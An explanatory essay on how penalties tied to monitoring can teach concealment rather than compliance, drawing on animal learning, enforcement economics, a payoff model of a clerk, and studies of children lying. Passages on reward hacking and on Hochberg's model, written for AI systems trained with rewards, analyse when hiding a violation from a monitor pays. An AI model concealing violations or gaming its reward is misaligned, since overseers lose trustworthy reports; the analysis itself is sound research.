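# How monitoring and punishment can teach concealment instead of compliance

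## What a penalty teaches: the basic ideas

Punishment is meant to discourage an unwanted act by attaching an unpleasant consequence to it. Parents, employers and courts all use it, and the consequence nearly always depends on somebody finding out. A person who faces a penalty can therefore avoid it either by keeping the rule or by breaking it where nobody notices. Psychologists and economists have long studied which response people learn, and researchers who train AI systems with numerical rewards and penalties now face the same question.

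An insurance company might deduct pay from its clerks for idle time. Software on a clerk's computer records keystrokes and mouse movements, and the clerk is fined a small amount after ten minutes without either. The task is to settle claims, which is what the employer wants. The software can't judge a settled claim, so it uses movement as the measure, the observable sign on which the penalty depends. The monitor is the software together with the manager who reads its log. After a few fines, the clerk discovers that moving the mouse occasionally while reading the news prevents them. The fines stop, but claims pile up as before. The clerk could also have avoided fines by settling more claims, and the log would have looked much the same because that work moves the mouse too.

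### How a penalty strengthens whatever ends it

In ordinary speech, punishment suggests pain or retribution. Behaviour analysts, the psychologists who study how consequences change what people and animals do, use the word more narrowly. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, an evaluation of therapies built on their work, gives the example of a driver who takes up two parking spaces and hears a passer-by call it inconsiderate. If the driver parks that way less often afterwards, the remark was a punishment. Nathan Azrin and William Holz defined the term by its effect in a 1966 review. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner had instead defined it by procedure, as taking away something good or presenting something bad, whatever happens next, as Duarte notes in a thesis on the history of the concept. A fine that changes nothing is therefore punishment under Skinner's definition but not under Azrin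 and Holz's. It is convenient to call the fine a penalty whether or not it works, and to keep "punishment" for a consequence that makes the act rarer.

Negative reinforcement, which people often confuse with punishment, makes an act more frequent because something unpleasant stops when the act occurs. For example, a driver fastens the seat belt to silence the chime. In avoidance learning, the person or animal learns to act before the unpleasant thing arrives.

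Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, a review of the animal experiments, illustrated the differences between escape, active avoidance and punishment with a rat in a six-foot alley that has an electrifiable floor. In escape, the shock starts when the gate opens and lasts until the rat reaches the far end, so the rat learns to run. In active avoidance, the rat has five seconds before the shock starts, and it usually learns to run fast enough to miss the shock altogether. In punishment, the experimenter first trains a hungry rat to run down the alley for food, then removes the food and electrifies the alley and the goal box. The rat soon stays where it started. The first two procedures require the rat to run, while punishment only requires it not to, so the rat can do anything that keeps it out of the alley.

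Skinner explained the mechanism in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953; republished by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014). If a rat presses a lever for food and receives a shock, whatever accompanied the press becomes unpleasant, including the sight of the lever and the rat's own movement towards it. The next time the rat approaches, these unpleasant cues build up. Turning away reduces them, and the relief reinforces turning away. Skinner thought this was the most important effect of punishment. The strengthened behaviour is "doing something else", which can be many things, and he warned against assuming that it is simply the opposite of the punished act.

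For the clerk, the warning is the ninth minute of inactivity or the sound of the manager's footsteps. Settling a claim ends the threat, but so does nudging the mouse or falsely telling the manager that a customer was on the phone. Resigning ends it permanently. Compliance, hiding, lying and leaving all bring the same relief, so the same process strengthens each of them, whether or not it is the response the employer wanted. Which becomes strongest depends on how often each works and what its drawbacks are.

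*Motivational Aspects of Escape from Punishment* (Azrin, Hake and colleagues, 1965) measured two of these responses at once. Animals were punished for the response that earned them food, but they could make a second response to escape to a situation without punishment. As the punishment grew more intense, they made the punished response less often and escaped more often. They escaped even when it meant losing food, and at intensities that had only mildly suppressed the punished response when escape was impossible. So a penalty can drive the subject away even when it is too weak to change the punished behavior much.

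The worry about concealment depends only on the claim that animals learn responses that end or prevent a shock, which is about as well established as anything in the psychology of learning. Skinner also proposed that a punished act declines *because* an alternative has displaced it, but this idea was much less secure. Dunham (1971) found that a decade of heavy research had produced no direct evidence that an alternative response reliably develops during punishment or that it causes the decline.

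People, unlike rats, can be told what the penalty is for, but they still have to connect it with what they did. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, had 135 psychology students play a trading game with two planets. Each click on a planet had an even chance of winning 100 points. After two rounds, clicks on one of the planets began to bring a pirate ship a fifth of the time, and the pirates took a fifth of the player's points. The game offered two ways to avoid the loss. A player could trade with the other planet, which paid just as well, or could pay 50 points for a shield, available on about half of the ships, and then go back to the dangerous planet. (The shield was an open and permitted move, so it is a model of protection from a penalty rather than of deceit.)

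On average, players gradually moved towards the safe planet, but according to Gilbert, in *Why punishment may work on some, but not all people*, nearly everyone either stopped trading with the pirate planet or carried on as before. Both groups disliked the pirates, but they differed in whether they had worked out that their own clicks were summoning them. Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Why don't some of us learn from punishment?*, describe a follow-up with players from 24 countries. Some of those who had missed the connection changed their behaviour once the researchers explained it, while others carried on. Most players showed the same pattern six months later. A person who keeps getting caught may therefore have learned neither to comply nor to hide.

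### The case against punishment and the laboratory reply

Skinner objected that punishment suppresses behaviour without removing it. His evidence came from extinction, the gradual fading of a response that no longer earns a reward. If punishing the first few unrewarded responses weakened the habit, the animal should make fewer responses in total before giving up. In the experiment he described, the response rate fell during the punishment but rose again afterwards, and the animal eventually made as many responses as expected without punishment. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971; passage reposted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2021), he also argued that punishing people for behaving badly leaves them to discover for themselves how to behave well.

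Murray Sidman, who had studied avoidance in the laboratory for years, extended this into an argument about society in his 1989 book *Coercion and Its Fallout*. *Reflections on Behavior Analysis and Coercion* (Sidman, 1993), a paper adapted from the book, argues that punishment can teach only escape and avoidance, often in forms the punisher did not intend. His example is the Code of Hammurabi, under which, as he tells it, a physician whose treatment failed suffered the patient's fate. The rule may have made physicians more careful, but it also gave them a reason to turn away the very ill. Sidman had no doubt that they did, though he cites no record of it. He thought people also learn to avoid the punisher: "Anyone who uses shock becomes a shock." And because punishment often works at once, the punisher is rewarded for using it and will use it again. Sidman accepted punishment in emergencies,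 such as stopping someone from injuring themselves, but denied that emergencies could justify it as a general method.

Solomon called the belief that punishment is ineffective a "legend". Skinner's early evidence for it came from slapping a rat's paw, but the effect of a punishment depends heavily on its strength. Experimenters found an orderly progression as they raised a shock from about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes. The animal merely noticed the weakest shocks. Somewhat stronger ones stopped the punished behavior, but it later recovered completely. Still stronger shocks left some lasting suppression, and the strongest stopped the behavior with no observable recovery. A shock close to the act also suppressed it more than a delayed one. Animals adapt to punishment, so one that starts mild and increases slowly tends to do less than one that begins at full strength. If this carries over to people,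 an employer's graduated warnings may have the same weakness.

Solomon particularly stressed giving the animal something else to do. In many of the experiments where punishment had only a passing effect, the punished response was the only way to get food, so the animal had to "take a chance or go hungry". In 1943, John Whiting and O. Hobart Mowrer rewarded rats for taking one route to food, punished them for taking it until they stopped, and then opened another rewarded route. The rats never took the old one again. In some of Solomon's preliminary observations, puppies swatted with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded for eating pellets would starve when horsemeat was the only food.

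Azrin and Holz reached a similar view in their 1966 review. They advised punishing every instance immediately and at high intensity, and leaving no unauthorised escape. A later shock study in the *Library of the History of Autism Research, Behaviorism & Psychiatry* cites them for the finding that even mild punishment can work well when some other response earns a reward. Azrin and Holz also acknowledged side effects, and counted driving the subject away from the punisher among the main drawbacks.

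More recent work has mostly moved towards Solomon's view. Fontes and Shahan (2021), in *Punishment and its putative fallout*, reviewed Sidman's list of harms and found the concerns reasonable, but found no strong evidence that the harms are universal, lasting or unique to punishment. *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment* (2022) revisited the old observation that responding returns once the shocks stop. In its experiment with rats, most changes in responding again followed the introduction or removal of the shock. But the paper argues that this does not make punishment a weaker kind of process than reward, because that conclusion depends on the assumption that rewards strengthen behaviour directly, which the paper rejects.

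I think the reply from laboratory experiments answers the claim that punishment does not work. It is a much weaker answer to the worry about concealment, because the equipment registers every press of the lever, so no rat can press it in secret. Outside the laboratory, a penalty is only as certain as the monitor's knowledge, and the person facing the penalty can often limit what the monitor knows.

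### Good behaviour while the punisher is present

Punishment can also produce real suppression that is limited to the settings where it is used. Lovaas and Simmons (1969), in an abstract reproduced in *Electric Shock Studies*, gave painful shocks to children who were injuring themselves. The self-injury stopped immediately but came back when the shocks ended. The suppression also varied between places and between people, depending on whether shock was in use there, so a therapist who saw the children only in the treatment room would have overestimated how much they had improved. Some other behaviour improved as well, however, so the effect was not purely local.

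Animals show the same pattern. Rats that stop pressing a lever because of punishment in one chamber will often start again in another. Places and people signal whether the penalty is in force, and these signals come to control behaviour, so the rat need not be cunning. Solomon treated this as one of the strengths of punishment. A house-trained dog, for example, has learned to distinguish indoors from outdoors, as its owner wanted. The same kind of learning becomes a problem when a rule is meant to hold all the time but is followed only when a supervisor is present.

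Punishing the evasion as well may not fix this. Solomon described work by J. M. Carlsmith in 1961, in which rats learned to run to avoid either a shock or a loud horn and were then punished for running. They stopped running sooner when the punishment was the *other* unpleasant event than when it was the one they had learned to avoid. Solomon also found, more generally, that punishing an avoidance response with the thing it was meant to avoid tends to strengthen the response at first. We don't know whether a lie told to escape a scolding works the same way, but these results are a reason not to assume that scolding the lie will remove it.

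### When a measure becomes a target

The clerk's employer has a second problem, which would remain if the fine were a bonus. Mouse movement may have tracked work quite well until someone started watching it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart described this kind of breakdown in British monetary policy. Relations between the money supply and other economic quantities had looked stable enough to guide policy, but they broke down when the authorities tried to use them for control. Goodhart's law, in its original form, is that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase.

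The psychologist Donald Campbell, writing at about the same time on how to evaluate social programmes, argued that the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in social decisions, the more pressure people will face to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. This is known as Campbell's law. He argued, for example, that a crackdown on crime under President Nixon mainly changed the crime figures, because police left offences unrecorded or moved them into less serious categories. Goodhart's version requires only that people change their behaviour when the policy changes, which they can do honestly, while Campbell's also includes tampering with the record.

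Computer scientists have a related term, specification gaming, for behaviour that meets an objective as written without accomplishing the intended task. When a trained AI system does this to gain reward, they call it reward hacking. The clerk's mouse-nudging would count as specification gaming, with the idle-time rule as the specification.

### What the concern claims

The concern that penalties teach concealment is narrower than Sidman's case against coercion. It applies where a penalty falls only on the breaches a monitor detects, and where the person can make detection less likely by some means other than keeping the rule. Some of the effort that the penalty provokes can then go into avoiding detection, so that a concealed violation replaces an open one. The amount of effort varies, and in some cases there is none because hiding is difficult or complying is easy. Solomon's experiments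 with puppies show that punishment can work.

A drop in recorded breaches is therefore weak evidence of compliance by itself, because successful concealment also produces one. Telling the two apart requires independent evidence about the task that carries no penalty and that the people under the rule are not adapting to. The clerk's employer could get this with little effort by quietly counting settled claims for a month and fining nobody over the result.

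## When hiding pays more than complying

Economists who study law enforcement usually measure the threat to an offender roughly by the expected penalty, which is the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. In *Crime and punishment*, Becker (1968) modeled a government that chooses how much to spend on police and courts, which affects its chance of catching an offender, and how large to make the punishment. A 10% chance of a $1,000 fine and a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine both have an expected penalty of $100, so someone who cares only about the average result should find them equally discouraging.

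Police are expensive, but a fine only moves money from the offender to the government. Becker therefore concluded that the cheapest way to deter an offence is to catch few offenders and fine them heavily. Later economists qualified this in many ways, for example by accounting for people's dislike of large risks. But most still assumed that the government alone determines the chance of detection and the offender decides only whether to offend.

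Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, let offenders spend money to lower their chance of detection, and found that the highest possible fine is then not always the best one. Cutting that chance by one percentage point is worth $1,000 to an offender facing a $100,000 fine and $2,000 to one facing a $200,000 fine. A lawyer who charges $1,500 for that reduction is therefore worth hiring only if the fine is $200,000.

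The law professor Chris Sanchirico argued in *Detection Avoidance* (2006) that penalising a violation discourages it, but also encourages the people who still commit it to put more effort into hiding it. That effort is a waste for society, and it can be large. Some American companies pay staff or outside auditors to make sure employees destroy old documents on schedule. A lawyer opposing one chip manufacturer in a lawsuit said the company held an annual "shred day" and at least once supplied pizza, beer and champagne.

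A larger fine can still deter, because the offender has to pay more either in fines or for concealment, and is worse off both ways. Stanley (1995), in *Optimal Penalties for Concealment of Crime*, describes a possible exception from his earlier work. A heavier speeding fine may persuade a driver to buy a radar detector. Once the driver owns it, each fast journey is less likely to lead to a fine, so the heavier fine could increase speeding.

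### Punishing the cover-up

Sanchirico argues that punishing concealment too gives people a reason to cover up the cover-up. Punishing that as well gives them a reason to hide the next layer, and so on. In one of his examples, the rapper Lil' Kim lied to a grand jury about a shooting. At the trial where a jury convicted her of those lies, she lied about having told them.

Raising the penalty for every layer of concealment at once doesn't remove the incentive to add another layer, and can strengthen it. Suppose the fine for each cover-up is $400,000. A manager who has already hidden a fraud can spend another $1,000 to hide the cover-up. This lowers the chance of a fine for the first cover-up by two percentage points but adds a one-point chance of a fine for the second. On average, the manager avoids $8,000 in fines and incurs $4,000, for a net gain of $3,000 after the $1,000 expense. If the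 fine rises to $1 million, the same $1,000 avoids $20,000 and incurs $10,000, and the net gain rises to $9,000.

In theory, punishing each layer of cover-up more severely than the one before would solve this. Sanchirico thought this hopeless in practice, because investigators would have to tell a third-layer cover-up from a second-layer one while the offender tried to blur the difference. The American federal sentencing guidelines did the opposite in 2006. A typical first offender faced about 18 months for obstructing justice, about six more for obstructing the investigation of that obstruction, and apparently nothing extra for any further layer.

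The regress is weaker than it first looks, as Sanchirico acknowledged, because someone who never hides the fraud has no cover-up to hide. A penalty that stops some people from covering up therefore also prevents their later layers of concealment, and this may outweigh the extra effort everyone else puts into hiding. He did not want to abolish penalties for perjury or obstruction, and he agreed that they help to deter the original offence by making punishment harder to escape. But he argued that they are a worse way to reduce concealment than the alternative he preferred.

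The alternative to punishing concealment is to make it less effective. Suppose a violator facing a $1 million fine can spend $11,000 to cut the chance of detection by ten percentage points. That lowers the expected fine by $100,000, so it is worth doing. If investigators change their methods so that the same $11,000 cuts the chance by only one point, the expected fine falls by $10,000 and hiding is no longer worth the expense. Because this approach adds no penalty for hiding, it gives violators no new reason to cover up their efforts to hide.

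Courts make it harder for witnesses to lie. A witness usually has to answer from memory without seeing the questions beforehand, while the lawyer can use notes and software to compare each answer with earlier ones. One unexpected question can expose a false story that took hours to rehearse. Prosecutors also offer leniency to people who testify against their partners, which gives an employee a reason to keep a private copy of a document the boss wanted destroyed.

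Making hiding harder isn't enough, because people may respond by trying harder. More investigation doesn't necessarily help either. If $5,000 of coaching can completely neutralise a damaging witness, questioning one more witness just gives the violator another witness worth paying $5,000 to coach.

Stanley is more optimistic about penalties. He considered cases where catching the offender also reveals the concealment, such as a speeding driver with a radar detector on the dashboard. The court can then lower the fine for speeding without a detector and raise it for speeding with one, until drivers no longer gain by hiding. In his model, whenever concealment is this easy to observe, some such change eliminates it and leaves society better off. This seems right for radar detectors, but it helps less with forged records, because the forgery itself is hard to notice.

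### A payoff model for anyone who works under a monitor

Malik and Sanchirico explain why a penalty produces some hiding, but not when a particular person will hide instead of doing the work. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) gives a simple model of that choice. Hochberg wrote it for AI systems trained with numerical rewards, but the payoffs could describe anyone who works under a monitor.

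Suppose the insurance company drops its rule about mouse movement and instead pays clerks a bonus for each claim they close. Some claims can't be settled, because the customer's papers no longer exist. For each claim, the clerk can do one of four things:

- work honestly, and give up if the claim proves impossible;
- close the file without doing the work, which is an open violation;
- close it and invent notes that make it look settled, which is a concealed violation;
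- report that the claim can't be settled.

The model sets the bonus at 1 and measures other gains and losses against it. The clerk gives up *e* in time and effort to work honestly on a possible claim, *k* to commit a violation, and a further *c* to conceal it. The monitor detects an open violation with probability dO and a concealed one with the lower probability dK. Before starting, the clerk thinks there is a probability *w* that the claim is impossible.

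The average payoff from honest work is then (1 − w)(1 − e), because the clerk gets the bonus minus the effort if the claim is possible and nothing if it isn't. With no penalty, the payoff is 1 − k for an open violation and 1 − c − k for a concealed one. Nobody has a reason to hide, since hiding only lowers the payoff. If violating lowers the payoff less than working does (k < e), open violation is the best choice on every claim.

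Now the company withholds the bonus whenever it detects a violation. An open violation pays 1 − dO − k and a concealed one pays 1 − dK − c − k. Comparing these payoffs gives three conditions:

- Concealed violation beats open violation if dO − dK is greater than c. The reduction in the chance of detection has to be worth more than it costs.
- On a claim that the clerk knows to be impossible, concealed violation beats giving up unless dK is greater than 1 − c − k. If hiding and violating are both cheap, the monitor has to catch nearly every concealed violation.
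- Concealed violation beats honest work once w is greater than 1 − (1 − dK − c − k)/(1 − e). The less confident the clerk is that the claim is possible, the more attractive hiding becomes.

Suppose honest work lowers the payoff by 0.4, a violation lowers it by 0.05, and concealing the violation lowers it by another 0.1. The monitor catches 90% of open violations and 30% of concealed ones. The table shows the average payoff of each choice under the original bonus and under four changes to it.

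| Choice | No penalty | Bonus lost if detected | Bonus lost, plus a fine of 1 | No bonus for any violation | Bonus lost if detected, 0.7 for an honest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.6(1 − w) | 0.6(1 − w) | 0.6(1 − w) | 0.6(1 − w) | 0.6(1 − w) |
| Open violation | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.85 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Concealed violation | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.55 |
| Report of impossibility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 + 0.14w |

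The penalty cuts the profit from open violation from 0.95 to 0.05, but concealed violation still pays 0.55. Honest work pays 0.6 when the clerk is sure that a claim is possible, so the penalty makes honesty the best choice again in that case. Hiding pays more once the clerk thinks there is more than about an 8% chance that the claim is impossible. If the claim is certainly impossible, hiding would stop paying only if the monitor caught more than 85% of concealed violations.

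So the same penalty can produce compliance on easy claims and concealment on hard ones. A clerk who can tell them apart hides only on the hard ones, but one who can't has to treat every claim alike. This second clerk works honestly on every claim if 5% are impossible, but hides on every claim if 10% are, including the 90% that honest work would have settled.

The threshold also depends on how hard the work is. If better software cut the effort required from 0.4 to 0.2, honest work would remain the best choice until the chance of impossibility reached about 31%. If the work instead became a little harder, raising the effort above 0.45, concealment would be the best choice on every claim.

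The clerk doesn't have to calculate any of this. In Hochberg's model, a choice becomes more common as long as its payoff is higher than the average of the alternatives, much as Skinner thought that relief strengthens whatever response brings it. A penalty can therefore appear to work at first, because if hardly anyone conceals to begin with, concealment takes time to spread even though it has the highest payoff from the first day.

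### What a larger fine does

If the company adds a fine equal to the bonus, a detected violation costs 2 in all. Concealed violation then pays 0.25, and honest work pays more until the chance of impossibility reaches about 58%. That is a large improvement on the 8% without the fine, and it supports Becker. The clerk who couldn't tell possible claims from impossible ones, and concealed violations on all of them when 10% were impossible, would now work honestly on all of them.

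Malik's point also holds. The fine more than doubles the gain from hiding a violation rather than committing it openly, from 0.5 to 1.1, so the violations that remain will be harder to find.

On a claim that is certainly impossible, honest work earns nothing, so hiding pays more until the fine exceeds about 1.83 times the bonus. That figure assumes the monitor never accuses an honest clerk. If it wrongly flags one honest file in ten, giving up also carries a risk, and the fine has to exceed 2.75 times the bonus. If it flags honest files as often as concealed violations, hiding is no riskier than honesty, so no fine is large enough to deter it.

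In the model a concealed violation has a fixed cost and a fixed chance of detection, whereas Malik's offenders can buy more concealment. Suppose the clerk could spend 0.4 on hiding instead of 0.1 and cut the chance of detection to 10%. With no fine this pays 0.45, less than the 0.55 from ordinary concealment, so the clerk has no reason to spend more. A fine of twice the bonus reduces the payoff from ordinary concealment to just below zero, but the more careful kind still pays 0.25, and ending that would take a fine of more than 4.5 times the bonus.

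Half-hearted enforcement leads to more concealment than either strict enforcement or none. If managers penalise only half of the violations they detect, a concealed violation yields 0.7 and honest work at most 0.6, so the clerk violates and hides it on every claim, even the easy ones. This happens when managers penalise between about 17% and 83% of detected violations. Below that range, clerks violate openly. Above it, honest work is again the best choice on claims they are confident about. A manager who is lenient out of kindness may therefore teach more hiding than a strict one.

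### Removing the payoff, or paying for the truth

The company could instead make sure that a violation earns nothing, whether or not anyone detects it. For example, it could pay the bonus only when the customer confirms that the money has arrived. An open violation would then lose 0.05 and a concealed one 0.15. Honest work never loses anything, so it is the better choice at every level of confidence.

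This remedy is the most reliable in the model, but it depends on removing the gain from every kind of violation. Hochberg points out that people repair the flaws their monitors reveal. If a clerk finds a way to fake the customer's confirmation and nobody notices, the old problem returns and is harder to see.

The other remedy is to keep the penalty and also pay the clerk for honestly reporting that a claim is impossible. The company has to check some of these reports, or the clerk could collect the payment on every claim. If a report earns 0.7, and the company checks 20% of reports and pays nothing for those it finds to be false, a report earns between 0.56 and 0.7 on average, depending on how likely the claim is to be impossible. Concealed violation yields 0.55, so it is never the best choice.

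Honest work suffers too. Reporting a claim as impossible pays more than working on it once the chance of impossibility exceeds about 5%, so people give up on many claims they could have settled. The clerk who can't tell claims apart, and who knows that 10% are impossible, would report all of them as impossible, which would end concealment but also stop most of the company's business.

More checking helps only up to a point. If the company checks about 23% of reports, clerks work honestly when the chance that a claim is impossible is below the old 8% threshold, and report when it is higher. If the company checks half of all reports, an uncertain clerk becomes afraid to report, and concealment is again the best choice when that chance is between about 8% and 57%. If it checks fewer than about 14%, clerks do better by reporting even claims they know to be possible. To find the right rate, the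 company has to know how much clerks gain by hiding violations, which depends on how many concealed violations its monitor misses.

Combining a fine with a payment for reporting works much better in this example. A fine equal to the bonus reduces the payoff from hiding to 0.25, so a payment of only 0.3 for reporting is enough to beat it. With checks still at 20%, clerks do best by working honestly until the chance that the task is impossible reaches about 55%, and by reporting after that, so hiding is never their best choice.

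The order in which the payment for reports and the penalty are introduced may also matter. Hochberg ran computer simulations in which a small network learned to choose among the four actions. When the payment and the penalty arrived together, concealment still dominated at the end of 50 of 100 runs. When the payment came first, 98 of 100 runs ended with honest reports. In the failed runs, concealment had apparently become established before reporting could spread. It is unknown whether people would get stuck in the same way.

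Robert Innes had proposed something similar for law enforcement in 2001. Offenders who turned themselves in would pay slightly less than they could expect to lose by hiding, counting both the risk of punishment and the cost of concealment. Sanchirico saw two problems with this. Some people are better at hiding than others, so a discount large enough to persuade them to confess would be larger than necessary for everyone else. People may also confess to a minor offense to keep investigators from finding a more serious one.

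### Why a fall in detections proves little

Suppose that before the penalty, clerks break the rules on 20% of claims, all openly, and the monitor catches 90% of these violations, so it flags 18% of all claims. After the penalty, the clerks break the rules on the same claims but conceal it, and the monitor catches only 30%, so it flags 6%. The manager sees flagged violations fall by two-thirds, although nobody's conduct has improved.

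If violations had really fallen, to about 6.7% of claims, and stayed open, the monitor would also flag 6%.

An independent check can distinguish hiding from real improvement if it catches more concealed violations than the monitor does. Suppose a second team phones a sample of customers and catches 70% of concealed violations and the same share of open ones as the monitor. If clerks have switched to hiding, the team flags 14% of claims and the monitor flags 6%, whereas both flag 6% if clerks have improved. The gap equals the share of claims with concealed violations multiplied by the difference between the two detection rates for them, here 20% × 0.4, or eight percentage points.

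By Hochberg's formula, a sample of about 110 claims would give an 80% chance of noticing this gap. If only 2% of claims involved concealed violations, about 1,100 would be needed for the same chance.

The comparison can understate or overstate concealment. If clerks learn about the phone calls and persuade customers to confirm their story, the second team misses what the monitor misses and the two agree. If the second team is more suspicious, or better at spotting open violations, it will find more even when nobody is hiding anything. Even a gap that does reflect concealment doesn't show that the penalty caused it. To show that, the company would need to have made the same comparison before the penalty began.

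### What the model assumes

Hochberg's numbers and those in the clerk example are invented for illustration. The conditions follow from the payoffs by simple arithmetic, but it is uncertain whether the payoffs describe real situations. Hochberg found his conditions broadly consistent with nine published experiments, nearly all on language models. But none of those studies measured the detection probabilities and costs, and none tested whether concealment begins at a particular level of doubt. In a set of published training runs that he reanalysed, serious failures were in fact less common under heavier penalties.

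For people, the most important assumption is probably that giving up goes unpunished. Many employers punish failure as well as cheating, which makes the penalty for cheating less effective. If an unsettled claim brings the clerk a reprimand worth 0.3, the fine needed to stop concealment on impossible claims rises from 1.83 to 2.83 times the bonus.

The model also leaves out conscience, but it can be added. Suppose a clerk dislikes cheating enough to lower the payoff from any violation by 0.1, and dislikes lying enough to lower the payoff from hiding one by a further 0.6. With no penalty, an open violation has a payoff of 0.85 for this clerk, which is still more than honest work. Once a detected violation forfeits the bonus, both kinds of violation have a negative payoff, and the clerk works honestly or gives up on every claim. A penalty that teaches one clerk to hide can therefore make another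 comply, even if the monitor is equally likely to catch them.

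## Children who break a rule and are asked about it

The choice between complying and hiding is easier to observe in young children than in clerks, because psychologists can tempt a child into breaking a small rule, film what happens and then ask about it. In the temptation test, an experimenter puts a toy behind the child, says not to peek and leaves the room while a hidden camera records. The experimenter returns and asks whether the child peeked.

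Parents and teachers usually have only the child's answer to tell them whether the child obeyed. The experimenter can also check the film, and so can tell a child who obeyed from one who peeked and denied it.

Victoria Talwar, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal who has run many of these tests, told Philip Trum that 82% of children peek at the toy within ten seconds of the adult leaving, and that 74% of the peekers then lie about it. The liars often give themselves away when the experimenter asks what the toy might be. One child denied looking, guessed that the toy was a red dog, and explained, "Because I saw it!" Children under seven usually have trouble with such questions, while older ones pretend not to know or invent an explanation for knowing.

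### Two schools in West Africa

In a 2011 study, Talwar and Kang Lee of the University of Toronto gave the test to 84 children aged three and four from two private schools in the same neighbourhood of a West African country. According to the university's *Harsh discipline fosters dishonesty in young children* (2011), staff at one school publicly and routinely beat children with a stick, slapped their heads or pinched them, sometimes for forgetting a pencil. Staff at the other school scolded children or gave them time-outs, and sent them to the principal for more serious offences. An experimenter who had grown up locally tested the children one at a time.

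Most children at both schools peeked at the toy when no adult seemed to be watching, so the beatings at the harsher school had not stopped most of its pupils from breaking the rule. The schools differed much more in how many of the peekers lied about it afterwards. Carol Church, who summarised the study for the University of Florida, reports that 94% of them lied at the harsher school and 54% at the milder one.

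The experimenter then asked the children who had lied to guess what the toy was. At the milder school about 70% of them named it and so gave themselves away, compared with about 30% at the harsher school, according to HuffPost. The rest deliberately gave a wrong answer or claimed not to know. Combining these figures gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 children who peeked:

| Out of 100 children who peeked | Milder school | Harsher school |
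|---|---|---|
| Admitted it | 46 | 6 |
| Denied it, then named the toy | 38 | 28 |
| Denied it and kept up the lie | 16 | 66 |

A teacher who asked both questions but had no camera would therefore find out about 84 of the 100 peekers at the milder school and only 34 at the harsher one. If the same share of children at each school had peeked, the teacher would conclude that pupils at the harsher school behaved far better.

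The three- and four-year-old liars at the harsher school in the peeking study kept up their stories about as well as six- and seven-year-olds in other studies, which surprised Talwar and Lee. Lying well takes some planning and self-control, as well as an understanding that other people can hold false beliefs, and earlier research had linked punitive surroundings to delays in children's general cognitive development. McGill University's *Spare the rod and develop the child* (2011) describes a companion study in which children at a West African school that used corporal punishment did worse on tasks involving planning, abstract thinking and delaying gratification than children at a school with milder discipline.

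Lee's explanation was that a child who expects a beating has a strong reason to try any strategy that might prevent it. Talwar similarly told Trum that such a child may as well risk a lie, "but you'd better be good at it". This is the same avoidance learning seen in laboratory animals, though the study measured only the children's lies and not how they had learned to tell them.

A serious limitation of the study is that parents chose the schools, so children were not assigned to them at random. Parents who accept a school that beats children may also hit their own children at home. The families in the companion study lived in the same neighbourhood and the parents had similar jobs, which makes a large difference in wealth less likely. But with only two schools, any other difference between them could have produced the result, and testing more children at each would not have solved this problem.

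Lying also becomes much more common between the ages of three and five. *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* cites research in which about 35% of three-year-olds and about 90% of five-year-olds lied to hide a violation. The milder school's 54% is about what those figures would suggest for three- and four-year-olds, while the harsher school's 94% looks more like the rate for five-year-olds.

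Even if the discipline did cause the difference, it could have done so in two ways. The children at the harsher school may have become practised liars who would lie anywhere, or they may only have had more to fear from confessing that day. If the cause was fear, a child from the milder school would have lied just as readily in their place. Lee told the press that corporal punishment "actually improves their lying skills", which assumes the first explanation. The lies told at the harsher school did hold up better, which is some evidence of greater skill, but frightened children may also try harder.

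### Threats and appeals to honesty

In *The effects of punishment and appeals for honesty on children's truth-telling behavior*, Talwar, Arruda and Yachison (2015) examined the effect of a threat more directly by varying what the experimenter told each child. The 372 children, aged four to eight, played a game in which they tried to identify toys by their sounds. For the last toy, according to Pacific Standard's *Yes, Mom and Dad, I Lied Sometimes—But That’s All Your Fault*, the experimenter played an unrelated sound, so a child could identify the toy only by looking. The experimenter then left the room for a minute.

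Some children heard that they would be in trouble if they had peeked, and others heard no threat. Within each group, some children heard that the experimenter would be happy if they told the truth (an external appeal), some heard that telling the truth was the right thing to do and that they would be happy with themselves if they did (an internal appeal), and the rest heard no appeal. This made six conditions.

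McGill University's *Punishing kids for lying just doesn’t work* puts the number of peekers at 251, of whom 167 lied, so about two-thirds of the children peeked and two-thirds of the peekers denied it. The Conversation gives approximate rates of lying in each condition. Subtracting these from 100% gives the share of peekers who told the truth:

| Appeal | No threat | Threat of trouble for peeking |
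|---|---|---|
| None | under 20% | under 20% |
| External: the experimenter will be happy | about 50% | about 50% |
| Internal: it is the right thing to do | about 60% | about 20% |

Among children who had heard the internal appeal, the threat doubled the rate of lying from 40% to 80%. If the peekers were spread evenly over the six conditions, each condition had about 42, so this is a difference of about 17 children. The threat made no noticeable difference to children who heard the external appeal or no appeal. More than 80% of those who heard no appeal lied even without the threat, so there was little room for lying to increase.

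Talwar concluded that punishment does not promote truth-telling, and the results in the table are consistent with that. Pacific Standard went further, reporting that punishment can make children lie more, which one of the three comparisons supports. The study tested only a warning from an experimenter the children would probably never meet again, so it provides little evidence about children whose parents or teachers carry out such threats every week.

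The children were told they would be in trouble if they peeked, so once a child has peeked and the experimenter asks about it, the child can avoid trouble only by lying. In the payoff model, this child is like the clerk with a claim that is certainly impossible, who earns nothing by working honestly. A threat that comes early enough might still stop some children from peeking, but it makes the consequences of confessing worse for those who peek anyway. The external appeal may have still worked despite the threat because it offered children something in return for confessing, which was a pleased adult.

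With each extra month of age, children were slightly less likely to peek, but those who peeked were more likely to lie and better at keeping up the lie. In a 2008 study, Talwar and Lee found that children's self-control and their understanding that other people can hold false beliefs predicted whether they lied, but not how long they waited before peeking.

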